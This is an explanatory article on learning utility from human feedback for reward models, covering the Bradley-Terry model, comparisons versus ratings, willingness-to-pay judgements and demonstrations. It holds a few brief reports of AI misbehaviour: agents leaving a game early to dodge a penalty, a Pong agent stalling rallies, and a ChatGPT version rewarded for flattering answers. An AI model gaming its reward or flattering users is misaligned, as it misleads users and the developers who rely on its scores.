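# Learning human utility from feedback: collecting judgements, generalising from them and limiting their cost

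## Learning a utility function from human judgements

Learning utility from feedback gives an AI system a goal that nobody has managed to write down as a formula. People judge examples of what the system might do. Their judgements reflect utility, a number for each outcome that is higher when the outcome is better by a person's own standards. Engineers fit a statistical model, called a reward model, to the judgements to predict the utility of an outcome, then train the system to produce outcomes that score well on the model. The approach is best known from language models, where researchers usually call it reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), but it also works for simulated robots and video games.

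### Why ask people at all

Some goals can be measured without human judgement. In a video game, for example, a system can train directly on the score, as Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*. Most useful tasks have no such score. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the examples of a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg. Nobody knows how to write a formula that determines from the robot's sensor readings whether the table is clean or the egg is cooked. An engineer can write a rough approximation, but training then optimises for that approximation, including its flaws. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, collect cases of this, including agents that left a game early to avoid a penalty.

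People can often still recognise a good outcome. Christiano's team wanted a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. The researchers, who knew exactly what they wanted, acted as the judges themselves, watching pairs of short clips and choosing which looked more like a backflip. With 900 of these answers, in less than an hour, the robot learned to flip, land upright and flip again. The researchers didn't have to write a formula for a backflip or steer the robot through one.

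It is impractical for a person to score everything the system does during training, because this kind of training can take hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, people judged less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, and the reward model scored the rest.

### The procedure

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts, and their project shows each step. They began with a language model they had already trained to imitate summaries written by the posts' own authors. This model was their first policy. A policy is the system in training, seen as a rule that gives each possible response a probability.

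For each post, they sampled summaries from several sources: the current policy, the initial policy, the human-written originals and some simpler baselines. Hired judges saw these in pairs and picked the better summary. The team released a dataset of 64,832 such comparisons. To make the reward model, they took a copy of the language model, gave it a new output layer that returns a single number for a post and a summary, and trained it until the summaries judges had chosen tended to score higher than the ones they had rejected. Finally, they used reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, to improve the policy. The policy wrote summaries, the reward model scored them, and the training algorithm made high-scoring summaries more probable. The researchers subtracted a penalty from the score for drifting away from the initial policy, because optimising too far for an imperfect score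 can make summaries worse in people's judgement. They could then sample from the new policy and repeat the process.

Judges preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter policy trained on human feedback to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large trained only by imitation. Some of the gain came from length, since the feedback-trained policies wrote longer summaries. With length held equal, preference for their summaries fell by about 5 percentage points, but judges still preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time.

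Kaufmann and colleagues describe the practical advantages of learning a reward model first. Engineers can test the reward model by itself before any policy depends on it, and the policy can train on responses that no one has judged. However, engineers fit the reward model to predict which of two outcomes a person will choose, then use its scores to train a policy, and a model that predicts those choices fairly well can still guide the policy's training badly.

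### The Bradley-Terry model

A comparison is a choice and a utility is a number, so something has to connect them. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that the chance of a judge preferring A to B depends only on the difference between their utilities, through the logistic function σ:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(u(A) − u(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(A) − u(B)))

If responses A and B have equal utility, each is predicted to win half the time. A is predicted to win 73% of the time if its utility is higher by 1, 88% if it is higher by 2, and 95% if it is higher by 3. The difference in utility between two compared responses is called their margin.

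Fitting a reward model r means choosing its parameters so that the comparisons people actually made come out as probable as possible. In practice engineers minimise a loss, which for each comparison is

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

and which they average over the whole dataset. If the model puts one response 2 points ahead and the judge agrees, the loss is 0.13. If the judge picks the other response, it is 2.13, so confident mistakes weigh heavily. Suppose 100 judges compare A with B and 73 choose A. With a predicted gap of 0 the average loss is 0.69, with a gap of 1 it is 0.58, and with a gap of 2 it climbs back to 0.67. The minimum lies at 0.99, exactly where the predicted share of wins equals the observed 73%.

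If all 100 judges had chosen A, there would be no minimum, because a wider gap would always fit slightly better and the estimate would grow without limit. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, give the general condition for finite estimates when each item has its own number: for every way of splitting the items into two groups, each group must contain an item that has beaten one in the other group.

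In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed that a person comparing two things perceives the strength of each with some random error and picks whichever seems stronger at that moment. This gives the Thurstone-Mosteller model if the errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), and the Bradley-Terry model if they follow a Gumbel distribution, which is similar but lopsided. Hamilton and colleagues note that the two models usually produce very similar fits. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo derived the Bradley-Terry formula in the late 1920s while rating chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry found it independently in 1952.

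In these older uses, statisticians estimate a separate number for each player or wine from its contests, so a wine that no one has tasted has no score. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) explain in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* that reward models replace these separate numbers with one function of the prompt (the user's request) and the response, which can score a response that nobody has compared. Kaufmann's survey dates the use of pairwise preferences in reinforcement learning to 2011. Christiano's team scaled the method up to deep neural networks in 2017, Stiennon's team applied it to summaries, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) applied it to GPT-3, a general-purpose language model, so that the model would follow users' instructions.

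Putting all outcomes on one scale is a strong assumption, but it leaves far fewer numbers to estimate. A hundred responses form 4,950 pairs, each of which could have a win rate unrelated to the others, but on one scale 99 numbers determine every utility difference. Some patterns of preference do not fit on one scale. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores reproduces their choices, though the fitting procedure still returns scores. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that these are the scores whose predicted preferences come closest to the real ones, on average over the pairs that appear in the data. The choice of pairs therefore affects the scores whenever the model is wrong.

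### What the scores leave open

Because the formula contains only a difference, adding the same constant c to every utility changes nothing:

σ((u(A) + c) − (u(B) + c)) = σ(u(A) − u(B))

Scores are even less determined for language models, because judges compare two responses to the same prompt. Zhao (2026) proves in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a different constant can therefore be added to the scores for each prompt without changing any predicted choice. If a reward model gives 5 to an answer about headaches and 2 to an answer about asthma, the headache answer is not necessarily better. Engineers choose a zero point by convention. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, shifted their scores so that the human-written summaries averaged 0. Such a shift does no harm in training, because training relies on which response to a given prompt scores higher.

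The scale is a convention too, and here Thurstone's picture helps. Let a judge perceive each utility with Gumbel-distributed error of typical size s. Then

P(A preferred to B) = σ((u(A) − u(B)) / s)

Doubling every utility and the noise scale s leaves all the predictions unchanged, so we can only learn the ratio of the utility gap to the noise from the data. The standard formula sets s to 1, which makes the judges' inconsistency the unit of measurement. A gap of one point then means that 73% of judgements favour the option with higher utility.

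The sizes of two gaps in fitted utility can be compared only if the noise is the same for both pairs, and it often isn't. A choice between A and B also does not record how much better the winner was. If judges nearly always notice a spelling mistake but often miss a wrong drug dose, the fitted model will have a large gap for the spelling mistake and a small one for the dose, even though any of those judges, once told about the dose, would call it far worse.

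Comparisons by themselves also cannot fix the relative utilities of options that no comparisons connect. If judges have compared A with B and C with D, but never an option from one pair with an option from the other, adding the same amount to the utilities of A and B fits the data equally well. *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on learning from the strength of preferences, applies this to reward models, arguing that their scores are comparable only where similar training comparisons link the responses or their features. A reward model that is one shared function can fill some of these gaps by treating similar responses alike, but whether it fills them correctly has to be tested.

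### Three demands that conflict

People who collect judgements to learn a utility function want each answer to provide a lot of information about utility. They also want the fitted scores to generalise to outcomes nobody judged, and the collection to use few resources, mostly people's time. Improving one of these tends to make another worse.

The most obvious trade-off is between how much information a judgement provides and how much of the judge's time it takes. In experiments by Christiano and colleagues, judges typically took three to five seconds to compare two clips, each one to two seconds long. Longer clips gave the reward model more information per comparison but less per frame. With very short clips, judges spent most of their time working out what was happening. Beyond a certain length, the time they needed grew linearly with the length of the clip, and the researchers chose clips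 of about the length at which this growth began. Whatever the clip length, a comparison with two possible answers provides at most one bit of information. In a medical example from Zhao, the judge prefers a cautious answer to a shorter one that omits a critical caveat. This choice doesn't show how much the judge values caution and how much brevity. Finding out would take many more comparisons or more detailed feedback.

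Generalisation suffers when a team collects all its answers in one place or at one time to save money. Christiano's team gathered all comparisons at the start of training. In the game Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never scored any, and repeated the same rally endlessly. A program gave the answers using the game's true score, so careless judges cannot have been the cause. The early comparisons covered the clumsy play of an untrained agent but not the situations it reached later.

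Wu and colleagues faced all three demands at once when they trained a model to summarise books. To judge a summary of a novel, a person has to read the novel, which the team estimated would make each judgement more than 50 times as expensive. They instead had judges compare summaries of short passages, then summaries of several passage summaries joined together, and so on up to the whole book. This made each judgement affordable, but every change in the policy altered the texts that the next level had to summarise, so the system kept receiving inputs unlike its training data. The final summaries matched human quality for about 5% of books and often left out important details.

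Judgements sometimes carry over to new material. Stiennon's policies were trained only on Reddit posts, but they wrote summaries of news articles almost as good as the human-written ones in the news dataset. However, news articles and Reddit posts are both short English prose, and the task was the same.

### An invented case

An example with round numbers makes these choices easier to follow. It is invented, and no real team or price list stands behind it.

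A team is building an assistant that answers the public's questions about health. The team has a budget of 20,000 dollars for 20,000 comparisons. For each one, a judge reads a question and two possible answers and picks the better answer, which takes two minutes and costs 1 dollar. The judging takes about 667 hours in total. At four seconds a comparison, about the pace of the people watching robot clips, judges could make 600,000 comparisons in the same time.

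Suppose the team also wants a written reason with every choice, and this doubles the time each one takes. At the same hourly pay, it can afford 10,000 judgements instead of 20,000. If it spends the whole budget on judging responses from the first version of the assistant, it will have no money left to judge new responses after training has changed how the assistant writes. If it samples questions in proportion to how often people ask them, most may concern colds and headaches, and the scores for an answer about how much paracetamol to give a two-year-old may be based on only a handful of comparisons.

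## Comparisons, ratings and measures of how much better

In the invented health project, judges read two answers and pick the better one. The team could instead ask them to rank four answers, rate an answer from 1 to 7, give it a thumbs up or down, or say how much more money the better answer is worth than the worse one. These formats differ in how much the team can learn from one judgement, the mistakes judges make, and the loss engineers should minimise to fit a reward model.

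| Format | What the judge does | Most that one judgement can tell | Loss that fits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Picks the better of two responses | 1 bit (1.6 with a "tie" option) | Logistic loss on the gap in scores |
| Ranking | Puts K responses in order | log2 K! bits (4.6 for four responses) | Plackett-Luce loss, a chain of choices |
| Rating | Gives one response a number from 1 to 7 | 2.8 bits | Squared error on the number |
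| Thumbs up or down | Approves or rejects one response | 1 bit | Logistic loss against a threshold |
| Graded preference | Picks a winner, "slightly" or "much" better | 2 bits | Logistic loss with several thresholds |
| Willingness to pay | States what the improvement is worth | No fixed limit | Squared error on the gap in scores |

A bit is the information in the answer to a question with two equally likely answers. The figures are upper limits, and judges who make mistakes supply much less. Someone who picks the better response 73% of the time, as Bradley-Terry predicts for a gap of one point, supplies only 0.16 bits per comparison about which response is better. Errors also reduce the information in a stated sum of money. If the errors vary as much as the true values, and both follow a bell curve, each sum carries half a bit.

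### Choosing and ordering

The Bradley-Terry loss does not allow for ties. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, let judges answer "equal" and then dropped those pairs before fitting. Most of their labels came from an AI judge, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo. A judge may favour whichever response comes first, so they showed it each pair in both orders and counted the pair as a tie if its answer changed. Ties made up 47.1% of the pairs, so nearly half of the comparisons they collected were not used to train the reward model.

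An extension of Bradley-Terry by the statistician Roger Davidson keeps the ties. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, used it for expert judgements of paintings:

P(A preferred to B) = e^u(A) / (e^u(A) + e^u(B) + ν e^((u(A) + u(B))/2))

The parameter ν sets how common ties are. A tie is most likely when the two utilities are equal, so each observed tie moves the two fitted scores closer together.

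*Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) describes the Plackett-Luce model for choices among more than two responses. The probability of choosing a response as the best is e raised to its utility, divided by the sum of the same quantity over all the responses on offer. With two responses, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. To fit a full ranking of four responses, engineers treat it as three successive choices: the best of four, the best of the remaining three, and the better of the last two. The loss is the negative logarithm of the product of the three probabilities.

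Ranking reduces how much a judge has to read. A judge who ranks four answers reads the question and each answer once, and the ranking settles all six pairs, whereas six separate comparisons would mean reading twelve answers. But the six results are not independent, because a judge who misreads one answer can get up to three pairs wrong. Shah and colleagues also show that the number of options in a choice changes the error only by a constant factor, not how fast it falls as judgements accumulate. They note that choices become noisier as options are added, and cite advice from psychology to offer no more than seven.

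Asking people for only the best and worst of a set takes less effort than asking for a full ranking. With four responses there are 12 possible answers, or 3.6 bits, and each answer settles the order of five of the six pairs. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, develops ways to teach robots from choices, rankings and graded comparisons, and calls the small amount of information in each comparison an important limitation of the approach.

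### Marking one response at a time

To fit a reward model to ratings, Bansal's team rescaled each mark a to lie between 0 and 1 and minimised

(σ(r(A)) − a)²

where r(A) is the model's score for the response. A rating offers something that comparisons within a prompt cannot, since a 6 for an answer about headaches and a 3 for one about asthma put both answers on one scale. That only helps if a 6 means the same thing each time.

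People often use the same rating scale differently. In a study by Zhao and colleagues, individual experts' average marks on a five-point scale ranged from 2.30 to 3.65. One expert gave a 1 or a 5 in 10% of cases, and another did so in 81%. The same person's ratings can also change over time. Tang, Fabbri and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, asked workers to repeat their ratings after a week, and the average rating moved by 0.92 points on a five-point scale.

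Ratings also bunch together when most responses are decent. Tang's team had workers judge how faithful summaries were to news articles, either by rating them on a five-point scale or by choosing the best and worst of four. In one set of articles, most summaries were accurate and many earned a 4 or a 5. When the researchers split the judgements in half, the four summarising systems' average scores in the two halves had a correlation of 0.46 for ratings and 0.88 for best-worst choices. In a second set, where quality varied more, the correlations were 0.93 for ratings and 0.90 for best-worst choices. So ratings are about as reliable as best-worst choices when responses differ enough to spread over the scale, but much less reliable when they don't. A ten-point scale helped a little in both sets.

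A thumbs-up or thumbs-down is the coarsest rating. A judge approves when the perceived utility exceeds some threshold c, so the loss for a thumbs-up is −log σ(r(A) − c), and for a thumbs-down −log σ(c − r(A)). In effect, the judge compares the response with an imagined one that is just good enough. If 95% of responses get a thumbs-up, one click gives at most 0.29 bits of information. In a deployed product, the users who click may not resemble the rest, and some reward flattering answers, as happened with a version of ChatGPT in 2025.

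### Asking for a grade of preference

A graded preference adds a rough size to a comparison. Suppose the judge can say that A is much better, A is slightly better, B is slightly better or B is much better. With g for the gap r(A) − r(B) and t for the threshold between "slightly" and "much", one suitable model is

P(A much better) = σ(g − t)

P(A slightly better) = σ(g) − σ(g − t)

with the same expressions for B when the roles are swapped. At a gap of 1 and a threshold of 2, the four answers have chances of 27%, 46%, 22% and 5%. The first two add up to the familiar 73%. Engineers estimate t together with the scores, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the chance of the grade that the judge gave.

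Tang's team tried a simple version, in which workers who had named the best and worst summary also scored the difference between them on a three-point scale. Agreement, measured on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.16 to 0.29 on the first set of articles and from 0.25 to 0.31 on the second. Even then, agreement on individual summaries was low, though the ranking of the four systems was steady.

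A grade of "much better" can mean that the difference is obvious or that it matters. A judge who uses it to mean obvious will give a spelling mistake and a wrong dose the same grade if both are equally easy to spot. The grades also have no fixed ratio, so we can't tell from them how many slight improvements make up for one large loss.

### Whether people compare better than they score

In theory, scores should always provide more information than comparisons, because anyone with two scores can work out which is higher. By the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, processing data cannot add information to it.

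Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested this on paid online workers. For each of seven tasks, they randomly assigned each of 100 people either to give numbers or to say which of two items had the larger number. They then converted the numbers into comparisons and counted how often each group put a pair in the wrong order.

| Task | Wrong when comparing | Wrong when scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
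|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |

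Taglines and search results have no true answer, so those rows show how often workers disagreed with each other. Comparing was more accurate and faster in every task. The theorem about information still holds, but it doesn't apply here, because people compare two things in an easier way than scoring each one and subtracting.

A score carries more detail than a choice, so pooled scores can give more accurate estimates than pooled comparisons even if each score is noisier. Shah and colleagues worked out when this happens, using Thurstone's model with normally distributed errors. With n scores for d items, the average squared error of the estimated qualities is d/n times the variance of the noise in the scores. With n comparisons, the error is also proportional to d/n. Which format is better therefore depends on the noise in each format and the spread of the qualities, not on the number of items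 or answers.

The exact threshold is harder to find because the theorem's upper and lower bounds for comparisons are so far apart. Comparisons are guaranteed to do better only if scores have at least 80 times the noise variance of comparisons, and scores are guaranteed to do better only if they have less than a five-thousandth of it. Most real cases fall in between.

A rough calculation shows how noisy a direct estimate of the gap between two responses can be while remaining as informative as a comparison. Under Bradley-Terry, one comparison between responses with a true win rate of p contributes p(1 − p) units of statistical information about the gap. A direct estimate with errors of typical size s contributes 1/s². The two are equal at s = 2 points for an even match and at s = 4.7 points when one side wins 95% of the time. Bradley-Terry assumes that a judge's perception of the gap has a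 typical error of 1.8 points. A direct estimate can therefore be about 10% noisier than that perception and still match a comparison on close pairs. On the lopsided pairs it can be 2.6 times as noisy, because almost everyone picks the same winner and further comparisons reveal little about the size of the win.

Spelling was the only task in the experiments where scores were noisier than comparisons but had a lower error after pooling. Shah's team drew five workers from each group, estimated the true numbers from their answers and repeated this 100 times. The squared error was 0.350 for scores and 0.358 for comparisons. It varied by 0.207 for scores and 0.122 for comparisons across the 100 repetitions, so the result is better treated as a tie. The workers who gave scores also took more than three times as long. For city distances, comparisons had about half the error of scores, 0.168 against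 0.330. The researchers advise collecting a few answers in each format on questions with known answers, and measuring the noise before choosing a format.

Those workers were not experts, and most of the questions had true answers. Zhao and colleagues studied experts making judgements of taste. Fifteen academics judged 150 Chinese paintings of three kinds, with five academics assigned to each kind. Each academic rated the paintings from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as composition and brush technique, and two days later compared pairs of them on the same qualities.

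The five experts agreed more often when they compared paintings than when they marked them. All five gave the same answer for 42.4% of pairs. Zhao and colleagues also worked out which comparisons each expert's marks implied for the same pairs, and these were unanimous for 28.7%. Some of this difference of about 14 percentage points may come from familiarity, since the experts had marked every painting before they compared any. All five gave the same mark to only 5.7% of paintings, but setting that figure against 42.4% overstates the advantage of comparisons, because a comparison had three possible answers and a mark had five. Five people answering at random would all agree 1.2% of the time with three options and 0.16% with five. Zhao and colleagues call these raw figures descriptive only.

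The comparisons took about 108 hours of expert time and the marks about 7, mostly because each expert compared 612 pairs but marked only 50 paintings. One expert's comparisons, about seven hours' work, gave a ranking that correlated at 0.86 with the full panel's comparisons. Marks from three experts, under an hour and a half in total, correlated at 0.91 with the full panel's marks. Because the two correlations have different targets, they don't show that marking gives a better ranking, but they do show that agreement per judgement is a poor guide to how much an hour of judging yields.

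Zhao's team then combined the formats. They used the comparisons to order the paintings, and set the scale with a few paintings whose marks the experts closely agreed on. Two fitting methods gave almost identical scores with these anchors but diverged without them. A few trusted ratings could similarly help to set a reward model's zero point for each prompt, which comparisons don't determine.

### When the formats disagree

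If ratings and comparisons measured the same utility, they would put responses in the same order. Bansal's team tested this on 500 pairs of responses from a small language model, Alpaca-7B. One group of 13 people rated each response alone from 1 to 7, and another 13 compared the pairs. The order implied by the ratings differed from the comparison in 59.4% of pairs. When GPT-3.5-Turbo judged over 42,000 pairs in both formats, the two differed in 58% of them.

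Most of these disagreements involve a tie in one format and a winner in the other. Ratings produce many ties because a seven-point scale cannot separate two good responses. Among the pairs with a winner in both formats, the ratings and comparisons people gave favoured different responses in 34%, compared with 50% expected by chance. Different people supplied the ratings and the comparisons, so ordinary disagreement between people accounts for part of that 34%. The same AI judge answered in both formats, so such disagreement can't explain why it reversed 38% of its clear verdicts.

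The pairs with consistent verdicts had larger differences in rating, so the reversals are mostly between responses of similar quality. People also seem to attend to different things when comparing responses than when rating them. In one case, people comparing two responses chose the denser one and found the other dull, while people rating each response alone marked the denser one down for not following the instructions.

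The format people used to evaluate responses affected which reward model did better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on the AI judge's ratings and another on its comparisons. Alpaca wrote 64 responses to each of 553 new instructions, and each reward model selected the response it scored highest. People then judged the selected responses against those of an older OpenAI model. When people compared responses, Alpaca's won 33.9% of the time without selection, 39.2% when selected by the ratings model and 45.1% when selected by the comparison model. When people rated responses instead, the gain over unselected responses was 5 points for the ratings model and 4.3 for the comparison model.

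The 0.7-point lead under ratings is too small to count as a reversal, but the comparison model's clear advantage did disappear. A team that trains and evaluates with comparisons alone would never find that out. The two reward models learned from about the same number of judgements, 24,600 ratings and the roughly 24,600 comparisons left after dropping ties from 46,500 pairs.

### Willingness to pay

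None of these formats directly measures how much an improvement matters. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, argue that without this information training cannot reliably find the best system. In their example, two models answer three prompts. Model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, and model B has better style on the other two. B wins two of the three comparisons, but A is far better overall if the medical correction is worth 100 and each improvement in style is worth 0.2.

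Their theorem covers every method that learns only from which response won, however many comparisons it has. The proof uses two hypothetical developers who agree about every pair of responses. Both think the first model is better on one prompt and the second model is better on another. They differ only in which prompt they consider more important, so one prefers the first model overall and the other prefers the second. Because their comparison data are identical, any training method must choose the same model for both developers, which is the wrong choice for one of them.

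The theorem matters only if training has to give up quality on some prompts to improve it on others. A system that could give the best response to every prompt would not face this trade-off. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 test examples through a training run with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The average loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with. Some of these increases may be random variation, but the result fits their claim that training improves some responses at the expense of others.

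One defence of comparisons is that the proof assumes each developer has fixed, error-free preferences, whereas real judges are inconsistent. Under the Bradley-Terry model, how inconsistently they choose reveals the difference in utility between the options. Two developers who weighed the prompts differently would then produce different win rates, so their data would no longer be identical.

Whitfill and Slocum give three replies:

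- Win rates reflect how easily people see a difference, so an obvious spelling mistake and a dangerous medical error can come out as equally important.
- Most datasets contain only one comparison for each pair, so there is no win rate to observe.
- The sums that their judges stated do not follow the distribution that they say Bradley-Terry implies.

The first reply is the strongest, because the defence depends on noise being equal for every kind of difference. Even if it is, very large gaps are a problem. A gap of 20 points predicts a loss only once in about 500 million comparisons, so no dataset could distinguish it from a gap of 100. The second reply is weaker, since a reward model pools similar pairs and can estimate a win rate from many single comparisons. But pooling fails where similar pairs are rare, and dangerous errors may well be rare. The third reply seems mistaken, because Bradley-Terry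 makes no assumption about how gaps vary from pair to pair. Its logistic distribution describes the noise around one pair's gap.

Their alternative borrows from economics. The judge picks the better response and then states the most they would pay to get it instead of the worse one. With w for that sum, the reward model minimises

(r(better) − r(worse) − w)²

With enough accurate answers, this method recovers the utility differences and hence the best model, if an extra dollar is worth the same to the judge at every amount. The judge puts a number on a difference, which avoids some of the trouble people have with absolute marks. Shah and colleagues analysed the same kind of answer in 2015 and found that its error also falls in proportion to the number of answers.

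Whitfill and Slocum collected more than 25,000 such judgements on responses from two public datasets. The judges reported that stating a sum made each item take about 6 to 10% longer. To check that the sums carried information, the researchers trained one model on the sums and another on plain comparisons, then used both to predict held-out sums. The model trained on sums had a 56% lower squared error.

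That result is weaker than it sounds, because a model trained to predict stated sums ought to predict them better than a model that has never seen one. It shows that the sums aren't pure noise and that the comparison-trained model didn't already contain the same information, but it can't show that the sums measure utility. There were only five judges, and each training item had a sum from one of them. On a small shared set, the judges agreed about 67% of the time. Nobody paid anything, and some judges gave values relative to a reference improvement instead of in dollars.

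Whitfill and Slocum cite research finding that real and hypothetical payments do not differ greatly. They divide each judge's amounts by that judge's typical spread, so exaggerating every amount by the same factor would do no harm. This also removes the effect of differences in wealth, but it would cause errors if one judge happened to see more important cases than another. Pooling people who disagree about what matters causes further problems.

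A better test is whether the sums lead to a choice that people endorse. In 401 small trials, judges compared two models that differed on only three prompts and said which they preferred as a whole. Training on the sums favoured the preferred model in 90% of trials, and DPO on comparisons in 83%. In the 48 trials where the methods disagreed, the sums were right in 44 and the comparisons in 16, with some ties counted as right for both. This is the best evidence for the format. However, the researchers had piloted several designs and expanded the one that looked promising, which tends to inflate a result.

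Full training on the real sums gave only small gains. Both methods agreed with the judges' choices on about 51% of new pairs, barely better than chance. When each pair was weighted by its stated sum, training on the sums reached 56.7% and DPO 52.8%. DPO did better on style. In a simulation, training on the sums had a much larger advantage, with 50% higher utility, but the researchers supplied exact utility differences without human error.

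### Comparisons or prices for the health team

A willingness-to-pay answer takes 8% more time than a comparison, so the team's 20,000 dollars will pay for about 18,500 answers instead of 20,000 comparisons. Each answer also includes a comparison, because the judge still picks a winner before naming a sum. If the sums turn out to be useless, the team can ignore them, and its estimates will be only about 4% less precise than with 20,000 comparisons.

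Asking judges how much they would pay for an improvement is worth the extra effort when the stakes vary a lot between questions and how often judges agree doesn't reflect that difference. Suppose a team can make one of two changes. One corrects the dose of paracetamol for small children, which affects 1 question in 100. The other makes the tone friendlier, which affects 30 in 100. Judges prefer the correct dose 95% of the time and the friendlier tone 73% of the time, so under Bradley-Terry the dose is worth 3 points per question affected and the tone 1 point. Over 100 questions, the dose totals 3 points and the tone 30, so the team improves the tone. If judges would pay 50 dollars for the correct dose and 20 cents for the friendlier tone, the totals are 50 dollars and 6 dollars, so the team corrects the dose.

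The same example shows the format's weaknesses. About 185 of the 18,500 answers would concern such doses, and because the loss squares each error, a judge who types 500 instead of 50 can distort the fit badly. Asking a second judge about every unusually large sum is a better use of money than capping the sums, since a low cap would discard information the team paid for. Another weakness is that judges who don't notice that a dose is wrong will put a low price on correcting it.

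Plain comparisons are enough if all the questions have similar stakes, or if the team only needs to choose the better of two answers to the same question. The cost also depends on how long each comparison takes. An extra 8% on a two-minute comparison is about ten seconds. People comparing robot clips need only three to five seconds per comparison, so ten more seconds would at least triple the time, and the same budget would buy at most a third as many answers.

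## Demonstrations, corrections and stated reasons

In the formats so far, judges react to existing responses, but they can also produce something themselves. A doctor on the health project could write a model answer (a demonstration), edit one of the assistant's drafts (a correction), list the features that make an answer good, or write a comment such as "ask how much the child weighs". Each of these usually takes longer than picking the best response, so the team needs to know how much more it would learn about utility.

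### Treating every act as a choice

An edited draft is neither a number nor a choice between two options on a screen, so it isn't obvious which loss fits it. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat it as a choice anyway. They assume that the person picks one option c from a set with the probability that the Plackett-Luce model gives, except that each utility is multiplied by a number β:

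P(c) = e^(β u(c)) / (sum of e^(β u(c′)) over every option c′ in the set)

The number β measures how reliably the person picks the best option. At β = 0 they choose at random. If three options have utilities of 0, 1 and 3, they pick the best one 84% of the time at β = 1 and 98% of the time at β = 2.

Some acts, such as pushing a robot's arm, are good or bad only because of what the robot does next. Jeon and colleagues therefore add a rule, called a grounding function, that translates each option into the robot's behaviour.

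| Act | Options in the set | Behaviour that each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two responses on the screen | The response itself |
| Demonstration | Everything the person could have done | The behaviour itself |
| Push on a robot's arm | Every push the person could have given | The robot's planned path, bent smoothly through the new position |
| Switching a robot off | Switching it off or doing nothing | Stopping there or carrying on as planned |
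| Instruction in words | Every instruction the person could have given | An average over all behaviours that fit the words |

For most of these acts, the set of options is implicit. When a doctor writes an answer, for example, nobody lists the others she could have written. This is useful because she considers far more possibilities than anyone could show her, but engineers who assume the wrong set of options will draw the wrong conclusion about what she prefers.

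Suppose engineers think there is a 50% chance that doctors value a short answer 2 points more than a long one, and a 50% chance that they don't care about length. Five doctors then each write a short answer. If they could have written long ones, the formula with β = 1 raises the probability that doctors value brevity from 50% to 94%. If the form had room only for a short answer, the probability should stay at 50%, because the doctors had no choice.

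### Cutting down the possible utilities

Jeon and colleagues illustrate the differences between these acts with a robot that crosses a small grid with a rug in it. Suppose the utility of a path is a weighted sum of three features:

u = w₁ × (time on the rug) + w₂ × (dirt on the rug) + w₃ × (reaching the goal)

Each possible utility is then a point in three-dimensional space whose coordinates are the three weights, and learning the person's utility means ruling out points.

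If someone who makes no mistakes prefers path A to path B, we can rule out every point at which B would score higher. These points all lie on one side of a plane, so each comparison cuts the space in half. In the example, the person prefers a path around the rug to one across it, which rules out every utility that rewards walking on the rug. Both paths end at the goal, so we don't learn whether reaching it is good.

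A demonstration rules out many possible utilities at once, because the person could have taken any other path, including ones that miss the goal or graze the rug. By showing the robot a clean path around the rug to the goal, the person rules out utilities that reward walking on the rug, dirtying it or missing the goal. A correction works similarly, but if the robot's path reached the goal both before and after the correction, we learn nothing about the goal.

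With only two features, and ignoring the overall scale, each possible utility is a direction on a circle. Each cut is a line through the centre, and the remaining directions form a wedge. If the lines fall at random angles, the wedge averages 360/(n + 1) degrees after n cuts, which is 180 degrees after one cut, 60 after five and 17 after twenty. Real judges make mistakes, so their answers make some directions less probable without removing them. When a judge prefers A to B, a utility that scores A one point above B becomes 2.7 times as probable, relative to one that scores B one point above A.

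### Whether a demonstration is worth more than a comparison

In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove three propositions that seem to favour comparisons. With unlimited feedback, comparisons leave a smaller set of possible utilities than demonstrations, corrections or emergency stops do.

The proofs work because comparisons can provide every constraint on the utility function that the other kinds of feedback provide. A demonstration shows that the best path is better than the alternatives from the same starting point, and a judge could compare each of those pairs directly. The judge could also compare two bad paths, which demonstrations never do. Corrections only relate paths with the same start, and an emergency stop only relates a path to a shortened version of itself. Larian and colleagues assume that at least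 one of the extra comparisons adds a new constraint, and the result follows.

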